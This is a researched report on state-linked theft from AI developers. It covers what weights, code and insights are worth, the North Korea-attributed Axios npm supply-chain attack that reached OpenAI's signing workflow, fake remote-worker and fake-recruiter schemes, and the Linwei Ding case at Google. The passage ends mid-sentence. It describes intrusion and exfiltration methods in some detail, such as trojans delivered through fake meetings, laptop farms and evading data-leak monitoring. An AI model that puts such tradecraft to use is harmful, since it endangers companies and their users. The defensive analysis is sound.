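# State-linked theft of AI source code and model weights, and how far published research has already spread the know-how

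## What is there to steal from an AI developer?

AI developers are companies that build large computer models that can write text, program, read images and operate other software. The best known include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research by an international group of experts. Much of what that money buys ends up as computer files or employees' knowledge, which a thief can copy without depriving the owner of it.

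Governments and security firms accuse hackers and insiders working for states, above all North Korea and China, of trying to steal from AI developers. How much such a theft changes depends partly on how far published research has already spread the know-how that was stolen.

### How developers make a model, and what each stage leaves behind

Work on a model begins with data. Developers and hired data workers collect huge amounts of text, images and audio, much of it from the public internet, then delete duplicates, filter out harmful material and put the rest into a standard format. They measure text in tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Arcee AI, a developer of open models, trained one of its models on 17 trillion tokens, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). That is nearly 13 trillion words, at the usual rate of about three words to four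 tokens.

The resulting dataset is less worth stealing than its size suggests. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, set training data aside partly because developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. A rival can do the same. Data that a company pays experts to write or gathers from its own users is probably more worth stealing, as is the company's method of choosing and cleaning the rest.

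Pretraining comes next. A model is a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has a strength. The training software runs the model through billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the strengths whenever the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or even hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Model weights* are the numbers a model learns in this way (engineers also call them parameters, especially when counting them). Anyone with the weights file and enough computers can run the model.

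All of this takes *source code*, the human-readable programs a company uses to train, test, run and sell its models. For pretraining, engineers write programs that split one huge calculation across thousands of chips and keep it going when some fail. They write more code for each later stage.

A freshly pretrained model contains a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The rewards may depend on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of the answer. Post-training needs less computing than pretraining but a lot of human labour. The developer then has a second, more useful set of weights, plus the ratings, tests and training recipes used to produce them. Since January 2025, according to the *International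 AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. The recipes are therefore probably more worth stealing than they used to be.

To deploy a model, developers combine it with a chat window, filters, web access and other parts, and offer the result through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' own programs send requests. Deployment also spreads around credentials such as passwords, API keys, and the signing certificates that prove to a customer's computer that software comes from the company. An attacker with a stolen certificate could pass off malicious software as the company's own. A thief with a stolen API key can use the model immediately, and the owner gets the bill. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks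 at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that a decoy AI service that the security firm Symantec set up in 2026 logged more than 127,000 outside requests, and that attempts with stolen keys were among the most common kinds. For an attacker inside a developer's systems, though, credentials are mainly useful for reaching everything else.

The remaining asset, the *algorithmic insight*, comes from every stage. It is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper. The term comes from *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, which draws on a workshop and follow-up talks with 20 experts. The study's definition covers network designs, ways of curating data, post-training methods, and tricks for running a finished model more cheaply or getting better answers out of it. It excludes raw data and weights.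 It also excludes what the whole field already knows, such as backpropagation (the standard procedure for working out how to adjust each weight), unless a company has packaged that knowledge into its own implementation. The study's examples come, almost unavoidably, from published papers, so they illustrate the kind of thing a company might be hiding but don't reveal what any company is hiding now.

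| Asset | Size | Where it sits | Who needs it | What a holder can do at once | How long it stays valuable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Terabytes | Company storage; much of the raw material is also public | Data and training teams | Little, without chips and months of training | Years if rare or paid for; otherwise hardly exclusive at all |
| Source code | Megabytes for a training pipeline | Code repositories, engineers' laptops | Most engineers | Study the methods, look for weaknesses | Months to years, fading as engineers rewrite it |
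| Model weights | About a terabyte for a trillion parameters | Data-centre servers | Many use the model; few need to copy the file | Run and modify the model, given server hardware | Perhaps a year, until open models catch up |
| Algorithmic insights | A sentence to tens of thousands of lines | Code, documents, messages, memory | A small team, or most of the research staff | Nothing to run; apply them to the next model | Weeks to years |
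| Credentials | Kilobytes | Laptops, servers, key stores | Each holder needs their own | Log in, use a model at the owner's expense, sign software | Until they expire or the owner revokes them |

The rows for weights and insights follow the two RAND studies fairly closely. RAND gave no figures for source code or credentials, so those rows are rough judgements.

### A terabyte against a page

The size of a weight file is a matter of multiplication:

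file size ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* page offers several models of that size for download. Real files are somewhat larger than this calculation predicts. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists a model with eight billion parameters, stored mainly at one byte each, as taking up 9.7 gibibytes (about 10.4 billion bytes).

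The rule also holds for one of the largest models that anyone can download. Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, stored in a four-bit format. At half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here* puts the actual download at roughly 1.56 terabytes. The format needs some extra numbers for scaling, and developers usually keep a few parts of a model at higher precision, which would account for the difference.

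A decisive training idea may fit on a page of plain text, which holds perhaps 3,000 characters, or three kilobytes. The one-terabyte file is some 330 million times as large. Participants in the workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held gave the example of attention, a mechanism that lets a model focus on the most relevant parts of its input. Most leading models now depend on it, and it is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

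RAND counted the size of the weights as an advantage for the defender, because a very large transfer is easier to notice or block. Ideas don't have this protection, and the important ones aren't reliably harder to steal than the rest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easily a company can defend it.

### What makes an insight easy to lose and worth taking

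The same study sorts insights by six properties, four concerning their protection and two concerning their value to a thief. The most obvious is complexity. One person can memorise a new prompt format that takes a few sentences to explain, but nobody can memorise a custom training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code.

Access means how many people need the insight to do their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a fictional company in which a researcher on the data team asks a colleague how a training recipe depends on the data. The colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and she saves a copy to her laptop. Neither has done anything malicious, but an attacker who breaks into the laptop or any of those employees' accounts gets a recipe worth, in the story, hundreds of millions of dollars in computing.

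The same recipe may exist as code, as a design document, and as tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing and that written descriptions do not fully convey. A hacker can copy the code and the document, but somebody has to hire the developers, bribe them or draw them out in conversation to get their tacit knowledge.

Observability is whether outsiders can detect the insight from the product. Any user could see that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, were a new kind of model, but a subtle change to the training procedure may leave no visible trace. Outsiders sometimes learn more than a company intends. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) presents a method for estimating a closed model's minimum size from how well it has memorised well-known texts. On 16 open models, whose sizes are public,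 the estimate never exceeded the true size, but it fell short by amounts that varied unpredictably.

Transferability is how widely an insight applies. The transformer, the network design built around attention, brought significant gains in translation, image recognition and speech recognition. A trick that speeds up one model on one chip is much less valuable to steal.

A secret technique can lose its value when the field finds something better or when another laboratory discovers it independently. The transformer dates from 2017 and is still in use, so it has held up extremely well against newer ideas. Nobody knows how long it would have taken another laboratory to discover it, because its inventors published it.

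### Using a model and being able to build one

Someone who steals weights gets one finished model without doing the research or paying for the training run. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture (the layout of the network) and the computing power to run it. An attacker may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, and RAND estimated the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further for some purpose) and escapes whatever restrictions and monitoring the developer imposed.

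"Immediate use" requires the right hardware. Kimi K3's weights are free, but iGeeksBlog warned that most of its readers could not run the model on a MacBook. A state with data centres would hardly face that problem. A more lasting limit is that the stolen copy becomes outdated as the developer builds newer versions.

An insight doesn't give a rival a model to run immediately, but it can improve every model the rival trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the post-training method that uses people's preferences as its reward. A rival that had obtained the core techniques before researchers described them publicly could have made all its later language models much more usable. Because weights let their holder use a model, while insights add to the capacity to build more, the study rates certain insights as, in some respects,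 more strategically valuable than any single model.

This is a judgement, since the study does not quantify the loss from the theft of any particular insight. It also depends on who the thief is. A group without chips, data and engineers could do little with a training recipe except sell it or use it to fill one specific gap. A country whose companies already train large models could have them use it in their next training run. The two assets also overlap, because weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

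### Closed and open weights

Some developers give their weights away. Anyone may download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, whereas customers of a closed model pay to send requests through an API and never receive the file (Leung, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*). An open-weight release doesn't have to include the training code or the data. Moonshot published K3's weights in July 2026 with a detailed technical report and three of its tools for training infrastructure (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The company may still have plenty of unpublished code and know-how.

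RAND points out that guarding particular copies of a model's weights has no value once the weights are public. Weight theft therefore matters for closed models, and for open ones before their release. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), open-weight models lagged less than a year behind the leading closed ones in November 2025. If the gap is still about that size, a state that steals the best closed weights gains general abilities that it could otherwise get from a downloadable model within about a year. A closed model's lead in a specialised field could last longer.

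### What "state-linked" claims rest on

A state-linked theft is one that a government, a court or a named security firm attributes to a state or to people working for one. Outsiders can seldom inspect the technical evidence, so they must judge the attribution largely by who makes it and how they word it.

Official wording is sometimes weaker than the headlines that follow it. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American models. The agencies write that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered it, and weaker than saying it certainly knew.

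Other claims come from officials talking to newspapers. In December 2026 the New York Times, citing US officials, reported suspicions that hackers tied to China had used the AI tool Artex to break into several US agencies. CISA, the US civilian cyber-defence agency, declined to comment, and the White House and the FBI did not immediately respond, according to a Reuters account published by Khaleej Times, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Beijing routinely denies such allegations.

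A third group of claims rests on security firms' own tracking of attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations* describes Chinese groups going after proprietary AI research and models, and draws on work by Google and the security firm Proofpoint. Proofpoint tracked a group, which it labels TA419, that sent password-stealing emails to AI policy specialists at US think tanks, universities and law firms. Firms generally define such groups by matching tools, servers and habits across attacks. This method can link attacks to each other quite firmly, but linking them to a particular government office is usually harder. Lee (2026), in the opinion piece *Dark models*, argues that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish.

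The public record also misses a great deal. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Outsiders can't check this, though RAND adds that most advanced, state-type intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. If the experts are right, the absence of public reports that a state has stolen a particular company's weights is only weak evidence that the weights are safe.

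## How do North Korean groups reach AI developers?

North Korean operations against technology companies usually start with one person, who may be a volunteer maintaining popular software, a manager filling a remote job, or a programmer looking for work. Sometimes the attackers are targeting that person's employer, but often they seem to take whatever the person can access. The best-documented case at a leading AI developer looks like the second kind.

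### The attack on Axios

Axios is a free library of JavaScript code that programs use to send requests over the web. Developers download it from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Many other packages depend on it, so it ends up in a lot of software whose developers never chose it. Google's *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) puts the main version at over 100 million downloads a week, while Microsoft (2026) puts Axios at over 70 million. This wide use makes Axios well suited to a *supply-chain attack*, in which an attacker reaches a victim by tampering with software or a supplier that the victim trusts.

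About two weeks before 31 March 2026, someone posing as the founder of a company contacted Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of Axios. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), posted to a security mailing list, reproduces parts of Saayman's public post-mortem, in which he described what followed. The attackers, who had also imitated the company, invited him to a workspace on Slack, a group chat service. It had the company's branding, channels that shared its LinkedIn posts, and profiles of supposed staff and other open-source maintainers. They then scheduled a Microsoft Teams video meeting, which several people seemed to attend. During the meeting, Saayman saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item, assuming it was related to Teams, but it was a remote access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control the computer.

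The attackers could now publish software in Saayman's name. Axios releases normally go out through an automated process that leaves a public link back to the source code. According to Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack*, the attackers bypassed this process using a long-lived npm access token, a kind of stored password. Their releases lacked the link, which was one of the clearest signs that something was wrong, but npm accepted them anyway. A rule requiring the link might not have protected Axios, because the automated process confirms who is publishing but not whether that person meant to publish, as Adventures in Nodeland later pointed out.

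At 05:57 UTC on 30 March, the attackers published a harmless version of a package called plain-crypto-js to give the package a history, and at 23:59 they published a malicious version. At 00:21 on 31 March they released Axios 1.14.1, and around 01:00 they released 0.30.4 for users of the older line. Their only change to Axios was to add plain-crypto-js to the list of packages that npm installs alongside it. Installing plain-crypto-js ran a script that fetched a trojan for Windows, macOS or Linux and then removed the traces of its own installation. The application that used Axios could keep working normally.

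An automatic scanner run by the security company Socket flagged the malicious package after about six minutes. According to Tenable's timeline, that was a quarter of an hour before the first compromised Axios release appeared. When users reported the problem on the project's page, the attackers used Saayman's account to delete the reports. Another Axios contributor noticed the deletions, told the community and contacted npm, which removed both versions at about 03:15. The first had been available for just under three hours.

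It is unclear how many computers the trojan reached in that time. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, wrote that the attack had likely exposed millions of users, but confirmed infections are far fewer. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*, the security firm Huntress found evidence of compromise on 135 machines, and the cloud security firm Wiz saw the malicious version run in 3% of affected environments. Both firms presumably see only part of the internet, so the true number is probably well above Huntress's count and well below CrowdStrike's estimate.

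### What the attackers reached at OpenAI

One of the computers that installed Axios in those three hours was preparing OpenAI's Mac software, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), published ten days later. OpenAI signs its Mac applications using GitHub Actions, a service that automatically runs the steps of building software. One of these workflows downloaded and ran Axios 1.14.1. It had access to the signing certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, the Atlas browser and two versions of the programming tool Codex, and to the material for notarization, Apple's check on software before release.

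OpenAI concluded that the malicious code had probably not copied the certificate, based on when the code ran, when the workflow loaded the certificate, and the order of the steps in between. It still decided to revoke the certificate, but gave Mac users until 8 May to update because immediate revocation might have stopped legitimate apps from installing or from opening for the first time. In the meantime, it worked with Apple to block new notarization under the old certificate. It also hired an outside forensics firm, reviewed everything notarized under the old certificate, and found nothing unexpected.

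OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had obtained any of its intellectual property, accessed user data or changed its software, and it said that passwords and API keys were unaffected. These are OpenAI's own findings, and outsiders can't check the timing argument about the certificate. The findings are plausible, though, because OpenAI reported exposure only in the signing workflow, and a stolen signing certificate would have endangered its customers more directly than its models.

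OpenAI blamed two misconfigurations. First, the workflow referred to a component by a floating tag, which can later point to different code, instead of a commit hash, which identifies one exact version. Second, OpenAI had set no minimum age for new packages, so the workflow would accept a release that was minutes old. A one-day wait would have kept out the Axios release, which lasted three hours. In its statement on a later attack through the TanStack libraries, which has not been publicly attributed to North Korea, OpenAI said it had sped up the introduction of such waiting periods after the Axios attack.

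Both failings are common. A company can spend heavily on guarding its weights and still have a build script, outside its research systems, that runs, without checking it, code a stranger has just uploaded.

### Who attacked Axios

Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike each attribute the attack to a group they link to North Korea. Security companies name groups separately, so Google's name is UNC1069, Microsoft's is Sapphire Sleet, and CrowdStrike's is Stardust Chollima. Microsoft says Sapphire Sleet overlaps with the activity that others track under the other two names.

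Larsen and colleagues attributed the attack to UNC1069 mainly on the basis of the malware. The trojan was an updated version of one that Google had previously tied to the group, and both versions identified themselves to the attackers' server in the same unusual way and used the same temporary folders. The researchers also found connections from a particular node of a commercial privacy service that the group had used before. Microsoft linked the account that created plain-crypto-js to Sapphire Sleet's infrastructure. It also noted that the group commonly rents servers from the hosting company involved, which is weaker evidence because anyone can rent from it.

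At least two partly separate lines of evidence point to the same group. The group's link to the North Korean state rests on earlier work by the same companies. Timing alone would not have been enough to identify the attackers, because a criminal gang called TeamPCP was poisoning other developers' packages in the same month, according to The Hacker News.

### Getting hired under a false name

North Korea also gets its people hired by foreign companies. According to Fortune (2025), it trains young men in computing and sends them in teams of four or five to countries including China, Russia, Nigeria, Cambodia and the United Arab Emirates, where they apply for remote jobs at American and European companies. Fortune cited a defector who said that each worker had to earn $10,000 a month. According to the US Justice Department, at least one company that employs such teams, Chinyong, is subordinate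 to North Korea's Ministry of Defense.

The workers need an American identity, an American address and somewhere to receive their pay. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, from April 2026, describes a network that provided all three. Between about 2021 and October 2024, the network used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies. The employers posted work laptops to what they thought was the new employee's home. The address was actually a "laptop farm", a house where an accomplice kept the laptops switched on and attached devices that let someone overseas control them, so that the connection seemed to come from inside the United States. Shell companies with no staff or business collected the money.

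Kejia Wang, who managed the American side of the scheme, received nine years in prison, and Zhenxing Wang, who hosted laptops, received seven years and eight months. Eight other defendants were still at large when the Justice Department announced the sentences. The scheme brought in more than $5 million for the North Korean government, or very roughly $50,000 per company, so many of the jobs were probably short or part-time. In a separate case from Georgia, the department said in November 2025 that two Americans had taken drug tests for the workers using their names.

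The Wang network's victims included a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The Justice Department first described the case in June 2025. Between about 19 January and 2 April 2024, an overseas conspirator accessed the contractor's laptop and files without authorization and took technical data. Some of the data was marked as controlled under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules on exporting military technology. According to The Stack, one of the network's laptop hosts was a serving American soldier with a secret-level security clearance.

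This is the closest case in the court record to North Korean theft from an AI developer, but the contractor makes equipment and is not one of the companies that train leading language models. The department hasn't said publicly whether the stolen files included models or AI code, or what happened to them. It describes the thief only as an overseas conspirator, without giving a nationality. The two Wangs pleaded guilty to conspiracies involving fraud and money laundering, and in Kejia Wang's case identity theft, so the convictions don't settle whether anyone placed a worker at that company to get its technology.

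In another indictment from June 2025, prosecutors in Georgia allege that a North Korean and a colleague spent months earning their employers' trust before stealing from them. The first man used a stolen identity to join an Atlanta blockchain company in about December 2020. The second joined a Serbian token company the following May and recommended a third, whom the company also hired. The first two were trusted to work on projects with access to their employers' digital money. In February 2022, the second man allegedly took about $175,000. In March, the first man, who had been at the Atlanta company for more than a year, allegedly altered the source code of two of its smart contracts, programs that move funds automatically, and took about $740,000.

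An employee like that at an AI company would probably have a better chance of taking source code or training recipes than the weights.

### How often technology and AI companies are the target

CrowdStrike calls the group behind many of these false hires Famous Chollima. From April 2025 to March 2026, the group accounted for 47% of the state-sponsored hands-on operations that CrowdStrike saw against technology firms. In a hands-on operation, a person works directly inside the system instead of relying on malware. A fake employee does this every working day, so the 47% figure probably overstates the scheme's size relative to quieter kinds of spying.

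CrowdStrike's better-known figure, that China-linked groups carried out 58.5% of state-sponsored "targeted intrusions" against the sector, comes from a different count. That count attributes 22% to North Korean groups, but TechInformed explains that CrowdStrike excluded Famous Chollima because its volume of activity would have skewed the result. The 22% therefore understates North Korea's activity. However, ordinary criminals carried out 65% of all hands-on operations against technology companies, so Famous Chollima accounted for about a sixth of the total at most.

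None of these percentages is about AI developers in particular. CrowdStrike's technology sector also takes in hardware, semiconductors, consulting and general software.

Okta, which sells software for managing logins, tracked more than 130 identities in the scheme up to mid-2025 and linked them to over 6,500 first interviews at more than 5,000 companies, according to figures quoted in Anvilogic's *Okta*. The count doesn't include how many of those companies hired someone. The workers apply widely, with little more than one interview per company on average, whereas a group trying to get into a few AI laboratories would presumably keep applying to the same ones.

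Okta also reported a "marked" increase in attempts to get jobs at AI companies or in AI roles, according to The Record. This is the most direct evidence that the scheme is moving towards AI, though a figure would make it much more useful. The increase may only reflect people applying for every well-paid, remote technical job, including those at AI companies.

Microsoft suspended 3,000 Outlook and Hotmail accounts that North Korean IT workers had created. The figure gives some indication of the volume of job applications, but not of how many succeeded.

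### Fake recruiters

Some North Korean hackers pose as employers. The security firm Expel studied a group that it calls HexagonalRodent and considers an offshoot of Famous Chollima. According to Help Net Security's *With AI’s help, North Korean hackers stumbled into a near-undetectable attack*, the group contacts software developers with job offers, usually on LinkedIn, or advertises vacancies on convincing websites for companies that don't exist. Applicants receive a coding test that infects their computer when they open the project or run its code.

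Expel found that the group had taken data on 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets from 2,726 developers' machines. The wallets held about $12 million, though nobody knows how much the hackers stole. The hackers targeted developers of blockchain applications, some of whom keep large sums on laptops that no corporate security team monitors. They didn't try to move from the developers' computers into company networks, which also made them harder to notice.

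An engineer at an AI developer who took the same test on a work laptop would give the attackers a foothold inside the company, perhaps with access to its code. Nothing technical prevents a group like HexagonalRodent from using that foothold. It seems to have held back only because it found stealing from wallets more rewarding.

Members of the group used ChatGPT, the AI code editor Cursor and an AI website builder. Several applicants, however, asked AI models to check the coding tests, and the models often found the hidden malware easily. Some of these applicants then publicly exposed the fake recruiters. Expel later saw members of the group running their own tests through American models, probably to see whether the models would detect the malware. OpenAI told Expel that a small number of accounts had made limited use of its models, and Cursor blocked accounts linked to the attacks.

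### Money or technology?

Most of the evidence suggests that these groups mainly want money. Larsen and colleagues call UNC1069 "financially motivated", and Microsoft says the group it calls Sapphire Sleet mainly wants cryptocurrency wallets. Okta says the main purpose of the false hires is to raise funds. It considers the choice of employers opportunistic, and espionage and extortion outlier cases. CrowdStrike also considers Famous Chollima's main motive financial.

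The Justice Department has accused APT38, a North Korean military hacking group, of four cryptocurrency thefts in 2023 totaling about $382 million. No public case shows North Korea earning a comparable amount from stolen AI code. Estimates of what North Korean workers hired under false identities bring in vary widely. The United Nations estimated $250 million to $600 million a year since 2018, according to Fortune. The FBI estimated hundreds of millions to $1 billion over five years, according to another Fortune article. The two ranges don't overlap, because even the UN's lowest figure comes to $1.25 billion over five years. Either amount is a lot of money for a country under heavy sanctions.

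Attackers who want money can sell what they steal from an AI company or threaten to publish it. The Justice Department says that North Korean IT workers have copied proprietary data from US companies and committed data extortion. Larsen and colleagues warned that secrets stolen in the Axios attack and others like it could lead to further supply-chain attacks, ransomware, extortion and cryptocurrency theft. If money was the aim, OpenAI was one of many organisations that happened to install Axios while it was compromised. SecurityWeek made a similar point about the group, but added that the access could also have been useful for espionage.

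Some official evidence suggests that North Korean groups seek technology as well as money. When the Justice Department announced its June 2025 cases, it listed export-controlled US military technology among the things North Korean workers had stolen. US prosecutors also say the workers' income pays for weapons programmes, which themselves need technology. Microsoft says Sapphire Sleet seeks intellectual property as well as money, but only intellectual property related to cryptocurrency trading and blockchain.

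Money remains the more likely motive in the cases described here. But the theft from the Californian contractor shows that a network set up to collect salaries will also take sensitive technology when it can. Motive is therefore a poor guide to how much an AI developer could lose, because a worker who wants only a salary has the same access to the code as a spy would. If the North Korean government wanted a particular company's methods, it might already have someone on the payroll, or a stolen password, from an operation with another purpose. There is no sign in these cases that access was handed over in this way, but outsiders would be unlikely to see it.

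### What North Korea does with AI itself

The value of a stolen model or technique to North Korea would depend on what the country can already do with AI. Most public evidence of this concerns hackers who use other people's models.

In August 2026 the South Korean security firm Genians described AI tools that Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group, had assembled on its own computers. The Next Web's *North Korea’s hackers are building their own AI tools* lists Ollama, GPT4All and Msty as open models, though they are better described as programs for running downloaded models on one's own machine. Genians says the group combined them with software for searching stolen documents, frameworks for chaining tasks together, and speech recognition. Kimsuky reportedly used these tools to write more convincing phishing emails, help develop malware and analyse what it had stolen.

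Running models locally hides the work from companies that log requests and look for abuse. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (October 2025) described a group of ChatGPT accounts whose Korean-speaking users had sought help with malware, password theft and phishing. OpenAI could see their requests and banned them. Their behaviour fitted what researchers know of North Korean hackers, but OpenAI said it couldn't itself attribute the accounts to North Korea. It found no evidence that its models had given the users capabilities beyond what was already public. A provider can't see how Kimsuky uses a model on the group's own computers, or cut off access to it.

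Genians' account rests on the firm's own research, which nobody has independently verified. Kimsuky also does not appear fully independent of commercial providers, because the firm says the group used Cursor too, and Cursor's maker was able to block HexagonalRodent's accounts.

If Genians is right, Kimsuky can install freely available software and use it effectively, as any competent programming team could. Training a large model is much harder, and neither Genians' finding nor OpenAI's shows that North Korea can do it. North Korea might therefore gain more from selling a stolen training recipe than from using it. Its hackers could use stolen weights, however, if they had the hardware.

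## What are China-linked spies and insiders known to have taken?

China is better placed than North Korea to use a stolen technique, because Chinese companies already train large models. In the best-documented theft with a Chinese connection, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files for almost a year while he made plans with companies in China. Because he stood trial, outsiders know fairly precisely what he took. By contrast, when companies and officials report Chinese hacking, they usually name a sector or give a number of targets, but seldom say what the hackers took.

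### What Linwei Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, where thousands of chips train and run AI models. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023.

Prosecutors' count of the files Ding copied rose from more than 500 to more than 1,000 as the case went on. By June 2026 it was 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* puts the material that contained trade secrets at more than 2,000 pages. Most of what Ding copied was therefore probably confidential but not part of the charges.

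Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets into seven categories. Three cover the tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip Google designed for AI: detailed specifications of its main components, documents on the chips and the machines built around them, and designs for the software that manages them. Two cover Google's machines for graphics processing units (GPUs), which it buys from another company, and the software that lets those chips work together. The last two cover a custom network card, the SmartNIC, and its software.

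None of the seven includes model weights. Someone with these files would know a great deal about how Google builds its infrastructure for training models, but couldn't use them to run a Google model. To copy the TPU, a company would also need a manufacturer able to produce it. The GPU material would be easier to use, because a Chinese company could apply the software designs to chips it already had. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* notes that US restrictions limit China's access to advanced GPUs, so knowing how to get more out of each chip is probably more valuable there.

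### How he got past Google's controls

Google logged employees' file transfers and ran software that monitored its network for certain data leaving it. It also restricted the files Ding took to employees whose jobs required them, but he was one of those employees. He copied the contents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Prosecutors say this helped him evade immediate detection, presumably because the software didn't recognise the new files as copies of the old ones.

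The trick was not very sophisticated, but it kept Google from finding the uploads for 19 months after the first one. The trial judge, Vince Chhabria, described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", although he later also called it "systematic" (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. Google had missed his earlier uploads but noticed this one. He told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier files. That month he downloaded those files to his own computer and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

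Around 29 December, after Ding had resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself as the chief executive of a Chinese startup at an investor conference in Beijing. Google searched his network history only after learning this, and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The FBI searched his home the day before his flight.

Google's investigators also found camera footage of another employee scanning Ding's badge at his office on three days when he was in China. Google had an automatic alarm that went off when someone entered a building in one place and logged in from another. If Ding logged in from China on those days, the scans should have triggered the alarm, but prosecutors don't say whether they did.

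### Two companies and a talent programme

Less than a month after the first upload, the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology emailed Ding about becoming its chief technology officer. The young company planned to make software for speeding up AI work on GPUs. It offered Ding about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Ding joined Rongshu's meetings with investors during a five-month stay in China.

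By May 2023 he had also founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. In a document he sent to a Zhisuan chat group, the company cited its experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and said, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

The evidence connecting Ding to the Chinese state is thinner and dates from later. In November 2023 he circulated a presentation that cited China's national AI policies. In December he prepared an application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. A Zhisuan memo from that month set out plans to sell services to government agencies and public universities. Prosecutors also told the jury that Ding meant to help two state-controlled entities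 with an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

### Why the espionage convictions fell

American law treats stealing a trade secret for a competitor and stealing one for a foreign state as separate crimes. The first, theft of trade secrets, carries up to ten years in prison for each count. Prosecutors must show that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically and knew that the theft would harm the owner. The second, economic espionage, carries up to 15 years. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that his actions would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. Under the Department of Justice's *1128. 18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four*, an instrumentality can be any organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors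 or manages. A state-owned company or a public university could therefore count, but an ordinary private startup would not.

A theft can count as espionage even if the state doesn't know about it. Ding tried to have the espionage charges dismissed, arguing that no government had sponsored or coordinated what he did and that he had never disclosed the secrets. Chhabria rejected both arguments in June 2025, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). He held that the benefit from the theft could be strategic, tactical or reputational, but that it had to go to the Chinese government. Helping China as a country or making money for oneself would not be enough. He already found it "dubious" that Ding had wanted to benefit the government and not just himself.

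On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of each crime. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges and said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government".

The dates troubled Chhabria most. Prosecutors had based the theft charges on uploads between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that Ding wanted to work with state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards. They replied that a jury could reasonably infer that he had planned this from the start. They also argued that his download in December 2023 was part of the same crime, which would have extended the theft into the period covered by the evidence of intent. Chhabria answered that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft of trade secrets. Ding's lawyer said that a few sentences at trial could have fixed the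 problem.

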